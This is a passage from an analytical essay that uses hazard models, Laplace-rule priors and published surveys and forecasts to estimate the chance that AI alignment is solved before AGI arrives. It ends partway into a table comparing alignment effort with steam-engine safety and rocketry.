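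Loury also gives the chance that a project wins by a particular date, which is its share of the total hazard multiplied by the chance that any project has finished by then. With annual hazards of 3 percent for alignment and 10 percent for AGI, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one is finished within ten years. That includes a 17 percent chance that alignment comes first and a 56 percent chance that AGI does. There is a 27 percent chance that neither is finished by then.

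These models leave out the accumulation of knowledge. A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that a team with twenty years of work behind it has the same chance of success tomorrow as a team that started this morning with the same budget. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, dropped this assumption by giving each firm a hazard of

λu + γz^ψ

where u is the firm's current effort and z is the knowledge it has built up. The constants λ and γ set how much each of these matters, and ψ sets whether additional knowledge has growing or shrinking returns. The older models are the special case in which γ is zero.

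If growing knowledge raises both hazards in the same proportion, the simple formula still holds, because each project's share of the total hazard stays the same. The formula fails if one hazard grows proportionally faster than the other. Suppose AGI's hazard stays at 10 percent a year, while alignment's starts at 3 percent and rises by one percentage point each year. Alignment's chance of coming first is then about 44 percent, instead of the 23 percent that the starting hazards give. So someone who expects alignment research to build on itself more than AGI research does would underestimate alignment's chance by comparing only today's hazards.

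Doraszelski also found that the firm that is behind may work harder to catch up. He mentions the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after a private rival, Celera Genomics, entered the race in 1998. Treating the two dates as independent rules out responses like this. The economist Vickers writes in a thesis that models of patent races miss important features of real races, partly but not mainly because they usually assume that uncertainties are uncorrelated.

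### If we know neither hazard

Nobody knows the hazard for alignment or for AGI. A few economists have studied races with an unknown hazard, though usually a single one that all the competitors share. In Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, the invention is either impossible, with a hazard of zero, or possible, with a known positive hazard for a given level of effort. As the race continues without a winner, every firm becomes more pessimistic and invests less than it would if it were sure of success. Because the firms are working on the same problem, one firm's failure is evidence to all of them that the invention is impossible. Alignment and AGI are separate problems, so we need two unknown hazards, and under independence each project's failures lower only our estimate of its own hazard.

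Let s be the effective elapsed time for alignment and a the effective elapsed time for AGI, that is, the years of failure so far plus any allowance for how hard the problem looked at the start. With one virtual success on each side, the chance that alignment is still unsolved after t more years is s/(s + t). The probability density for the date of the solution is the rate at which this falls, s/(s + t)². The chance that AGI has not arrived by that date is a/(a + t). So the alignment-first probability is

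P = ∫₀^∞ s/(s + t)² · a/(a + t) dt

Let r = a/s, and measure time in multiples of s by writing x = t/s. The integral becomes

P = r ∫₀^∞ 1/((1 + x)²(r + x)) dx

We can split the fraction into three simpler ones:

1/((r − 1)(1 + x)²) − 1/((r − 1)²(1 + x)) + 1/((r − 1)²(r + x))

The first integrates to 1/(r − 1). The other two together integrate to −ln r/(r − 1)², where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by r gives

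P = r/(r − 1) − r · ln r/(r − 1)²

The answer depends only on the ratio of the two effective elapsed times. If the times are equal, r is 1 and the last formula divides by zero. But the integral is then ∫₀^∞ 1/(1 + x)³ dx, which is one half, as it should be for two projects with identical prospects.

A second check is to swap the projects, which replaces r with 1/r. The formula then gives −1/(r − 1) + r · ln r/(r − 1)². Adding this to the original gives (r − 1)/(r − 1) = 1. The two probabilities should sum to 1 because, under these priors, one project or the other must eventually come first.

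The integral is needed because we would lower our estimates of both hazards if more time passed without either event. Putting today's average hazards, 1/s and 1/a, into the constant-hazard formula gives a/(a + s), which is right for the next few months but not for later years. With effective times of 25 years for alignment and 70 for AGI, this shortcut gives 74 percent, while the full formula gives 67. After another century without either event, the average hazards would be 1/125 and 1/170, and alignment's share of the total would have dropped from 74 to 58 percent. Not knowing the hazards therefore moves the answer closer to one half.

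### Four cases

To use the formula, we need to decide when each project started. For AGI, the usual choice is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Alignment has no equivalent event. One candidate is 2001, when Yudkowsky published a book-length proposal for designing a "friendly" AI. Another is 2014, around the time the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a technical agenda restricted to tools that would specifically help with designing aligned systems. As of 2026, these dates give alignment 25 or 12 years of failure, compared with 70 for AGI.

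The first two cases apply the time-invariant Laplace rule to both projects. The other two use first-trial probabilities from the range Davidson proposed for AGI, and start counting alignment trials in 2001. All four use one virtual success, treat each calendar year as a trial, and ignore evidence about current AI systems.

| Case | Effective time for AGI (a) | Effective time for alignment (s) | r | Chance that alignment comes first |
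|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, alignment from 2001 | 70 | 25 | 2.8 | 67% |
| Laplace, alignment from 2014 | 70 | 12 | 5.8 | 77% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 for both | 370 | 325 | 1.14 | 52% |
| 1/300 for AGI, 1/1000 for alignment | 370 | 1,025 | 0.36 | 34% |

### Is youth an advantage?

The Laplace cases favour alignment only because work on it began later. They count 70 years of failure against AGI and at most 25 against alignment. Moving alignment's start date from 2001 to 2014 raises its chance by ten percentage points, even though the date doesn't affect how hard the problem is or how much researchers know about it.

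The same rule would give any project that began in 2025 and has failed for one year a 95 percent chance of finishing before AGI, whether the project was to write a better spreadsheet or to send people to another star. This result is absurd, and it arises because the rule is biased towards optimism when the record is short. The same bias produces most of the advantage in the first two cases.

A small part of it may be real. If two problems looked equally hard when people began work on them, the one with fewer years of failure should get better odds, because we have seen less evidence that it is hard. But a late start is not much reason to think the two looked equally hard. Few people would work on aligning AGI before they took AGI seriously, and for most of the field's history there were no capable general-purpose systems to experiment on. A problem that people start on late for these reasons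 might be easy or very hard. MIRI's agenda raised the possibility that people could design generally intelligent systems before they understood reliable reasoning well enough to build an aligned one.

Mathematics is one of the few fields where we can test whether older problems are less likely to be solved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 still open. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being settled each year, regardless of its age. If that model were true, an open conjecture from 1900 and one from 2000 would be equally likely to be settled first.

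However, the data are too limited to establish this. Three other families of distributions fitted about as well, including ones in which the hazard changes with age. Hisano and Sornette also think the list is probably missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove, since a problem often becomes famous by remaining unproved. The number of mathematicians also grew throughout, which could hide any tendency for old problems to be harder.

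Their paper also contains a forecast that seems to mishandle elapsed time. They gave P versus NP, a central open question in computer science, a 41 percent chance of being solved by 2024. At 1 percent a year, the chance over the twelve years from 2012 would be only 11 percent. They say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but 41 percent is what the same rate gives over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. They seem to have counted from 1971, ignoring the four decades in which nobody had solved it. When a race is already under way, the calculation should count only the years from now on.

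Calendar years may also be the wrong measure. A year in which a few dozen people work on a problem is a weaker attempt than a year in which tens of thousands do. Suppose we apply the time-invariant rule to research effort instead of time. If researchers have put N person-years into a problem without solving it, the chance that it is still unsolved when the total reaches M is N/M. If the total grows at a steady rate g, this chance is e^(−gt) after t years, which is the same as having a constant hazard of g. We can then return to the first formula, with growth rates in place of hazards:

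P = g_S / (g_S + g_A)

Here g_S is the growth rate of all the alignment research ever done, and g_A is the growth rate of all the AGI research ever done. The formula does not include the age or size of either field. For example, if the alignment total grows at 20 percent a year and the AGI total at 30 percent, alignment has a 40 percent chance of coming first. Young fields often grow quickly in percentage terms, so youth may still help, but only while the fast growth lasts.

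This version also gives a rough estimate of how much expanding the field would help. *How hard a problem is alignment* expresses doubt that alignment is on track to be done in time, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. If the two totals had been growing equally fast, a lasting doubling of the alignment total's growth rate would raise the chance that alignment is solved first from 1/2 to 2/3. That is probably too generous, because the rule treats the thousandth person-year as being as useful as the first, adjusting only for what failure has taught us. It also assumes that the AGI side does not speed up in response.

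### How hard each problem looked at the start

The start date for alignment hardly matters once we use Davidson's first-trial probabilities. With 1/300 for both projects, dating alignment from 2014 instead of 2001 raises the chance that it is solved first from 52 to 53 percent. With 1/1000 for alignment, the chance is 34 percent either way. The effect is small because 13 years is little compared with 325 or 1,025, although it is a lot compared with 25.

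The answer depends instead on the two first-trial probabilities. This table covers Davidson's whole range for AGI and uses the same range for alignment because nobody has a better one. It counts alignment research as starting in 2001.

| | AGI 1/100 | AGI 1/300 | AGI 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment 1/100** | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| **Alignment 1/300** | 39% | 52% | 69% |
| **Alignment 1/1000** | 23% | 34% | 51% |

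The probability that alignment is solved first is always close to one half along the table's diagonal, where the two problems looked equally hard. It ranges from 23 to 81 percent in the rest of the table, and the elapsed years do little to narrow that range. Someone who uses these priors to argue that alignment will probably come first, or probably won't, is mostly stating a judgement about which problem is harder.

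For alignment, the three rows correspond to an initial 50% chance of success within about 100, 300 or 1,000 years. Davidson found the comparison with other ambitious but feasible technologies most informative, and it seems to fit alignment about as well as it fits AGI. That would be a reason to start with similar numbers for both.

There are reasons to depart from equality in either direction. A method that must keep the risk from superhuman systems below 1 in 1,000 has to work where nobody has been able to test it, which suggests a lower number for alignment. But alignment might need only careful, ordinary engineering, which suggests a higher one. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram with five possible levels of difficulty for alignment, from trivial to impossible, with the Apollo programme in the middle. *How hard a problem is alignment* says that disagreement about where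 alignment falls on this scale explains much of experts' disagreement about the risk. The same uncertainty would spread alignment's first-trial probability over several rows of the table, and perhaps beyond both ends.

The essay's own guess is that alignment research is about 10 to 20 percent done. If the work since 2001 achieved that much, the rest would take 100 to 225 years at the same average pace. An estimate like this should not be used as the first-trial probability in the formula, because it already reflects what researchers have and have not achieved. Updating it on 25 years of failure would count some of the evidence twice. Anyone who trusts such an estimate should extrapolate from it directly and allow for the field's growth.

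### Changing the number of virtual successes

All the cases above use one virtual success for each project. Using fewer has two effects. Each year of failure lowers the hazard by more, which hurts the older project's chances. The prior on each hazard also becomes vaguer, which pulls the answer towards one half. Using more virtual successes does the opposite, and as the number grows we approach the case in which we knew both hazards from the start and learn nothing from failure.

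When both first-trial probabilities are 1/300, the number of virtual successes makes little difference. The answer is 53 percent with half a virtual success on each side and 52 percent with one, and it approaches 50 percent as the number grows. The number matters more when one problem looked harder than the other. With 1/1000 for alignment and 1/300 for AGI, the corresponding answers are 39, 34 and 23 percent. The 23 percent matches the first example because 1/1000 and 1/300 are in the same ratio as 3 and 10 percent a year.

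So a forecaster who is confident that alignment is the harder problem should give it a lower chance of being solved before AGI arrives than one who only suspects it is harder. But within Davidson's preferred range of 0.5 to 1, the difference is at most about five points in these examples, much less than the effect of changing a first-trial probability by a factor of three.

### When the race would end

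The probability that alignment comes first counts all future dates, however distant, and under these priors most of it comes from dates more than a century away. When both first-trial probabilities are 1/300, the median date is about 325 years from now for alignment and 370 for AGI. There is a 60 percent chance that neither will have happened by 2126. Alignment has a 52 percent chance of coming first, and 31 of those percentage points come from cases where neither has happened by then.

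Here are the four cases again, with the chance of each outcome in the next ten years.

| Case | Alignment first, within ten years | AGI first, within ten years | Neither within ten years | Years until even odds that at least one has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, alignment from 2001 | 26.9% | 10.6% | 62.5% | 16 |
| Laplace, alignment from 2014 | 43.1% | 9.2% | 47.7% | 9 |
| 1/300 for both | 2.9% | 2.6% | 94.5% | 143 |
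| 1/300 for AGI, 1/1000 for alignment | 1.0% | 2.6% | 96.4% | 233 |

The second row is hard to believe. It gives researchers a 43 percent chance of having a trustworthy method for aligning superhuman AI within ten years, purely because they have not been failing for long. The last two rows put the chance of AGI in the next decade too low, at under 3 percent. That could be reasonable only for someone as isolated as Davidson's imaginary forecaster.

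Looking so far ahead also means assuming that people keep working on both problems, for centuries if necessary, and that both can be solved. If there is a 20 percent chance that no method could ever meet the chosen standard for alignment, the 52 percent in the third case falls to 42 percent. A chance that AGI is impossible raises the probability, because alignment would then come first whenever anyone solved it, although there would be no AGI to align.

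The 52 percent in the third case is compatible with a very poor outlook for alignment in the near term. It averages over AGI arrival dates as different as next year, when researchers would have had almost no more time, and the twenty-fifth century, when they would have had four hundred more years. Somebody who expects AGI within ten years needs to know the chance that researchers will solve alignment in that time, which is only about 3 percent under the same prior.

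## Comparing the result with surveys and earlier estimates

Few people have tried to estimate the chance that researchers will solve alignment before AGI arrives. Three attempts from 2022 to 2024 relied on people's judgement rather than on the number of years alignment has gone unsolved. One gave 59 percent, another gave 1 percent, and the third looked at how uncertainty about which comes first affects the risk of catastrophe. Their forecasts of when AGI will arrive are now well out of date, but we can still work out why the answers differ so much.

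### Apart Research's 59 percent

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their expected dates for AGI on a whiteboard. When they tried to do the same for alignment, they found that very few of them had ever thought about when it would be solved. According to *Safety timelines*, the few who offered a date ended up at 2037. Apart Research, which published the account, does not report how many people gave a date, and was still asking readers to help define what solving alignment would mean.

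For illustration only, Apart modeled the date of solving alignment as a normal distribution centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. It drew alignment dates from this distribution and, independently, AGI dates from a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Alignment came first in 58.73 percent of the draws. The distribution has no lower limit, so about 7 percent of its alignment dates fall before 2022 and always count as earlier than AGI. Excluding them would lower the result to about 56 percent.

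It is unclear which Metaculus forecast Apart used. Its formula has the label "weak AGI", but elsewhere Apart writes only "AGI", and Metaculus has separate questions for weak and general AGI. Erich Grunewald lists the four tests for weak AGI in a comment on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). A typical graduate could pass all four easily. A single system must pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, score at least 90 percent on a test of common-sense language understanding, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

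The median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI fell by nine years between April and October 2022. *AI safety and timelines*, an essay on Metaculus, puts it at 2037 on 10 April. A blog post of 19 April, *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* (2022), gives 2033 and then, in an update, 2029. Hadshar's summary of a forecasting tournament held that year gives a median of 2028 by 31 October.

An AGI forecast with a median of 2028 could hardly have produced Apart's result of 58.73 percent. Half of the AGI dates would fall in 2028 or earlier, and Apart's curve gives alignment only an 18 percent chance of coming before 2028, so that half could contribute at most about 9 percentage points. Even if alignment always came first in the other half, the total would be only 59.2 percent. To reach 58.73 percent, nearly all of the later half would have to lie beyond about 2060, with the earlier half clustered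 just before the median. A more plausible forecast with the same median might give equal chances to 2024, 2026, 2028, 2033 and 2045, and alignment would then come first 31 percent of the time.

The forecast for general AGI fits much better. In its review of AGI timelines, Epoch AI recorded it on 11 October 2022 as a 10 percent chance by 2025, 29 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2039, 63 percent by 2050 and 83 percent by 2100. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates and use Apart's alignment curve, alignment is solved before AGI arrives about 59 percent of the time. So Apart probably used the general forecast and mislabelled it.

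About 37 of those 59 percentage points come from the 37 percent chance that AGI would arrive after 2050, by which time a solution is almost certain on Apart's curve. The answer therefore depends heavily on whose AGI forecast is used. In the tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave a median of 2060 for a similar kind of advanced AI, with a 90 percent range from 2035 to 2120. Using their dates would raise the estimate from 59 percent to about 87 percent. Metaculus users have since moved their median earlier, to April 2030, on *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, so the same alignment dates would give a lower estimate today.

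Apart's exercise suggests that getting the median of each distribution roughly right matters more than modelling the tails well, at least when the two medians are close. Its normal distribution puts the chance of solving alignment by 2053 at about 95 percent. An elapsed-time curve with the same even odds at fifteen years would not reach 95 percent for 285 years. Yet with that much more cautious curve, alignment is still solved before AGI about 55 percent of the time under the general AGI forecast. The exercise doesn't test whether 2037 was a sensible median for alignment.

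Apart also used its dates to adjust estimates of the risk from AGI, which averaged 28.73 percent across 24 researchers. It assumed that a solution would work 90 percent of the time and lowered the risk for each year according to the chance that a solution existed by then. For AGI in 2037, when that chance is 50 percent, the adjusted risk is 28.73 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 16 percent. Apart acknowledges in a footnote that many such estimates already account for safety research, in which case the adjustment counts some of the benefit of that research twice.

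### Froolow's race against catastrophe

In 2023 Froolow used answers to the previous year's *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* to simulate which would happen first: a solution to alignment, a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, or an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule.

Froolow started from Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six steps that must all go badly. That method gives the chance that AI ever completes the steps, but ignores whether something else might happen first. Froolow kept a similar series of steps and gave each one a duration. He fixed the probability of each step at the survey's average and, in each of thousands of runs, picked the dates at random from respondents' answers. AI arrived before 2070 in every run. Alignment meant a solution that reduced the risk of AI getting out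 of control to zero, and Froolow treated respondents who gave no date for this as believing it impossible.

Without the race, the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8 percent. With it, the risk was 6.7 percent, which is about a third lower. (Froolow's text at one point calls this a 30 percent increase, but that is a slip.)

The risk falls because the median dates for catastrophe and alignment are close. The survey's median for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow elicited it, and the median for alignment was 2060. On the median dates, alignment would come a few years too late to prevent catastrophe, but people are uncertain by decades, so alignment will sometimes come first. For example, if the medians are 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, and each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years, alignment comes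 first 41 percent of the time.

Uncertainty about the dates can also raise the estimated risk. If the median date for solving alignment had been earlier than the median date for AGI, fixing both dates at their medians would have implied that alignment always arrived in time. Letting the dates vary would have added some chance that it arrived late.

Alignment also accounts for only part of the reduction. Froolow notes that quite a lot of the probability moved to other disasters, which can happen before an AI catastrophe does. About 32 percent of the runs that would otherwise have ended in an out-of-control AI catastrophe ended some other way, so alignment prevented fewer than a third of these catastrophes.

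The survey also shows how much the choice of AI milestone matters. Only one respondent expected alignment before the invention of AI, but about 20 percent expected it before catastrophe, even though both comparisons use the same people and the same alignment dates. Among those who thought alignment possible within a century, 65 percent expected it before catastrophe. If the 20 percent and the 65 percent count the same answers, only about a third of respondents thought a solution possible within a century, and the median of 2060 must leave out many of the pessimists.

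Froolow then compared extreme dates for the invention of AI. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though Froolow had little confidence in that figure. Forecasters answering a 2022 Metaculus question about existential risk and the date of AGI also expected delay to reduce the risk, but by more. They put the risk at 50 percent if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28 percent if it arrives in the 2030s, and 15 or 16 percent if it arrives between 2040 and the end of the century. By their estimates, most of the benefit of delay comes early. Their answers may reflect more than extra research time, since a world in which AGI takes until 2060 may differ from ours in other ways.

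Froolow acknowledged that the model treats alignment as a single event, assumes that researchers lack time when they might instead lack money or expertise, and does not allow for governments responding to the danger by funding more research. Froolow also acknowledged that some of the survey questions were ambiguous. In an exploratory version that also counted a reliable test for misalignment as success if it came before AGI, the estimated risk fell considerably further, which suggests that the definition of success could matter as much as letting the dates vary. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow's companion essay, called the data "essentially a glorified survey of rationalists", meaning members of an online community that has worried about AI for years.

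Froolow's model is a good check on the method of an elapsed-time calculation. It confirms that we should compare whole distributions, since comparing two median dates can mislead. We can't use it to check the alignment prior, because its alignment dates are guesses by people who also had no solved example to learn from.

### The Metaculus forecast of 1 percent

Metaculus has also asked directly, *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* In December 2024, the combined forecast of 211 people was 1 percent, with a range of 1 to 4 percent. The forecast had been 10 percent in April 2022.

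*AI safety and timelines* explains that the question's "control problem" includes not only alignment but also other approaches, such as limiting what an AI can do, so more outcomes count as a yes. But the answer is no if researchers find a solution after weak AGI, even if they find it before superintelligence. In April 2022 this seemed a minor restriction, because forecasters expected the gap between the two to last about six months. By October 2026, the median gap on Metaculus was 28 months, so the question could exclude a solution that arrives two years before superintelligence.

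The figure could have fallen from 10 percent to 1 because forecasters expected weak AGI sooner, even if they were no more pessimistic about safety research. When they gave 10 percent, the median date for weak AGI was fifteen years away. A constant 0.7 percent chance of success each year gives a 10 percent chance over fifteen years. Leong reported in March 2023 that the median was a little over two years away, and the same yearly chance gives 1.4 percent over two years.

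Forecasters could also give a low number here without expecting disaster. In April 2022 they gave a 41 percent chance that superintelligence would not turn out well. If the people answering the two questions held similar views, they must have thought a good outcome was about as likely as not even without a solution in advance. They may have expected people to manage without one, or to find one after AGI but before superintelligence.

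It is unclear how much to trust these forecasts. In a comment on Leong's post, Vasco Grilo looked at Metaculus' record using Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. For AI questions, the community's forecasts a year before the answer was known scored 0.254, although Metaculus' own weighted version scored 0.107. There were only 13 such questions, and just one had a forecast three years ahead. This is very little evidence of how well forecasters can predict, decades ahead, whether a research problem will be solved.

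### From 59 percent to 1 percent

Most of the gap between Apart and Metaculus disappears if we change the dates for alignment and AGI. The table uses Apart's normal curve for alignment, centred on either Apart's date of 2037 or the 2060 median from Froolow's survey. It uses the October 2022 forecast for general AGI, and the five equally likely dates from 2024 to 2045 given earlier for weak AGI.

| Median date for alignment | Chance of beating general AGI | Chance of beating weak AGI |
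|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 59% | 31% |
| 2060 | 34% | 1% |

It takes both changes to move the answer from Apart's figure to about the one on Metaculus. The bottom-right figure of 1 percent is fragile because none of the five dates is later than 2045. If the forecast also gave weak AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2100, that figure would rise to about 11 percent.

Different definitions of a solution probably explain part of the gap between 2037 and 2060. Apart's few respondents had no agreed standard, while Froolow counted only solutions that removed the risk completely.

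The methods also differ. Apart draws the two dates independently, while someone who forecasts the order directly can account for anything that would affect both. But a direct forecast doesn't show the dates behind it, so if a forecaster says 1 percent, we can't tell whether they think alignment is very hard or weak AGI is very close.

A weaker standard or a later deadline can also raise the estimate. In Mantic's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, a small group of traders gave a 35 percent chance that experts will agree on a clear safety plan by one year after AGI arrives. The plan would have to be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the Moon landing, but nobody would need to have carried it out.

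### What the estimates imply about difficulty

In the table, we translate all three sets of judgements into first-trial probabilities for alignment. Each is the probability that would have produced the corresponding forecast in 2022, assuming one virtual success and yearly trials. For the Metaculus forecast, we treat the median date for weak AGI, 2037, as certain.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Chance of a solution | First-trial probability, counting from 2001 | First-trial probability, counting from 2014 |
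|---|---|---|---|
| Apart's few respondents | 50% within 15 years | None is high enough | 1/8 |
| Froolow's survey | 50% within 38 years | 1/18 | 1/31 |
| Metaculus, April 2022 | 10% within 15 years | 1/115 | 1/128 |

If alignment research began in 2001, no first-trial probability can reproduce Apart's 2037, because after 21 years of failure, even a project that had seemed certain to succeed in its first year would have a median wait of 21 more years. Apart's respondents must have been relying on something other than the record, such as recent progress or hope. The survey median implies a much higher first-trial probability for alignment than Davidson's range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for AGI. Only the Metaculus forecast comes close to that range, near its optimistic end.

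This does not show that Davidson's range is too low for alignment. The forecasters already knew how research had gone up to 2022, so using their figures as priors would count that evidence twice. It would also be a mistake to use the survey for alignment but not for AGI. With the survey's 1/18 for alignment and Davidson's 1/300 for AGI, the elapsed-time formula gives an 81 percent chance, as of 2026, that alignment comes first, although only one of the survey's respondents expected alignment before AI's invention. The respondents were more optimistic about alignment than Davidson's range implies, but they were even more optimistic about how soon AI would arrive.

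## Updating both priors on what is known in 2026

In 2026, a more tempting mismatch is to take the AGI date from current forecasts but estimate the alignment date from elapsed time alone. An elapsed-time prior ignores everything research has achieved. After the last few years of AI progress, hardly anyone would use one to forecast AGI, but fewer people think to replace it for alignment too.

### Updating only the AGI side

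Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, and we keep an elapsed-time prior for alignment with an effective elapsed time of s years. If AGI arrives after t years, the chance that researchers have already solved alignment is 1 − s/(s + t). Every t between 0 and 10 is equally likely, so we average over the ten years:

P = 1 − (1/10) ∫₀^10 s/(s + t) dt

The integral of 1/(s + t) is ln(s + t), which gives

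P = 1 − (s/10) · ln((s + 10)/s)

If we count alignment research from 2001, s is 25. The logarithm of 35/25 is about 0.336, so P is 1 − 2.5 × 0.336, or 16 percent. The table compares this with the earlier calculation, which based both dates on elapsed time.

| Alignment prior | s | Alignment first, if AGI also has an elapsed-time prior | Alignment first, if AGI comes within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
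| Laplace, counting from 2022 | 4 | 88% | 50% |
| Laplace, counting from 2014 | 12 | 77% | 27% |
| Laplace, counting from 2001 | 25 | 67% | 16% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2001 | 325 | 52% | 1.5% |

When s is much larger than ten, the formula is close to 5/s, because AGI is five years away on average and alignment has about a 1/s chance of being solved in each of those years.

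The case for starting in 2022 is that ChatGPT came out late that year. Very few alignment researchers had been able to use a conversational language model before then, so the earlier work was arguably on a different problem. But the resulting 50 percent comes almost entirely from the high probability the rule assigns to young projects.

The last row shows the problem with updating only one prior. The two projects looked equally hard at the start, and their chances were nearly even. We then took into account what AI research had produced, which cut the median wait for AGI from 370 years to five. We didn't do the same for alignment research, so its median stayed at 325 years. The resulting 1.5 percent could still be roughly right if alignment research has achieved very little, but the calculation gives no reason to think it has.

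### When forecasters expect AGI

Ten years was only an example, and several well-informed people now expect AGI much sooner. The news site Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate on 25 November 2026. He put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent. By minimal AGI he means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

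Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that he expects AGI in two to three years. In June he had said three to five, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is more than Legg's minimum. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity.

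AI Futures Project has changed its forecast the most. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Readers' comments on the group's previous update quote Kokotajlo's August forecast as 23 percent, with a median of November 2028. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November.

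Lifland and colleagues checked this against several simple extrapolations, including one of how much of Anthropic's research AI already does. Most of the extrapolations gave a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a "superhuman AI researcher". By then, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group published in a hurry and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it doubts they would change the main conclusions.

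Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the inference from automating AI research to automating everything else. METR's finding is evidence that AI companies are automating their own work. But people who expect AGI later often think the hard part will be other fields, where AI needs data that it can't generate by running experiments on a computer, so they could accept everything METR found without changing when they expect AGI.

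The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, gives much later dates. Its broad milestone requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile across mainly non-physical occupations and, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), to do so at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

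Different definitions explain some of this spread, but probably not most of it. The panel's milestone covers many jobs and includes a limit on cost, so it could come years after minimal AGI. But AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should also beat most professionals at their jobs' cognitive tasks, and Lifland and colleagues think such AI may be only a year away. Unless such AI is extremely expensive, the two groups disagree about the future of AI by roughly twenty years.

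Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. This is a reason to take the near forecasts seriously, especially as the institute's panel answered months before METR's estimate. It's weaker evidence about 2050, because forecasters who underestimate progress on the next benchmark can still be right about the last obstacle.

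Both kinds of forecast also depend on assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so their dates are too early for anyone who expects governments to intervene. The panel's medians are conditional on its milestone arriving before 2100.

### A near date and a distant date

To use these forecasts, we can replace the ten years in the formula with any number of years H:

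P = 1 − (s/H) · ln((s + H)/s)

For a near forecast, let H be 3. This gives AGI a 36 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which is at the low end of the range from Lifland and colleagues, and rules out arrival after 2029. For a distant forecast, let H be 48, which gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2050. Both are simplifications, since no forecaster believes that the chance of AGI stays flat and then suddenly drops to zero.

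| Alignment prior | AGI within 3 years | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, counting from 2022 | 25% | 50% | 79% |
| Laplace, counting from 2001 | 6% | 16% | 44% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 2001 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7% |

Someone who can't decide between the near and distant forecasts should calculate the chance that alignment comes first under each, then average the two chances. With the 2001 prior and equal weight on each forecast, the result is 25 percent. Averaging the two expected waits for AGI first, and then applying the formula, would give 31 percent. That is too high because lengthening the average wait raises the chance less than shortening it by the same amount lowers it. About nine-tenths of the 25 percent comes from the case where the distant forecast is right.

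### How much alignment work has been done

Treating alignment the same way means asking what its researchers have achieved. The most detailed attempt in 2026 is *How hard a problem is alignment*, the essay cited earlier for its guess that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. It estimates how much work went into each of the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, the middle three levels of difficulty on Chris Olah's diagram.

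For steam engines, the essay counts only the work of making them safe. This work, which included boiler inspection, safety valve engineering and the development of thermodynamics, took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900. For Apollo, the essay counts all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, about 3.5 million person-years. Since 2001, people have spent between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years on AI safety and alignment, with a middle value of about 10,000.

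That range is wide because the essay combines several estimates by AI models, based mostly on McAleese's count of safety researchers. The models disagreed about how many people to add for those the count leaves out, and some of their ranges didn't overlap. The width matters less than one might expect because the essay uses the range to find where the other two fields stood after the same amount of work, and both fields grew quickly.

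| Person-years spent | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
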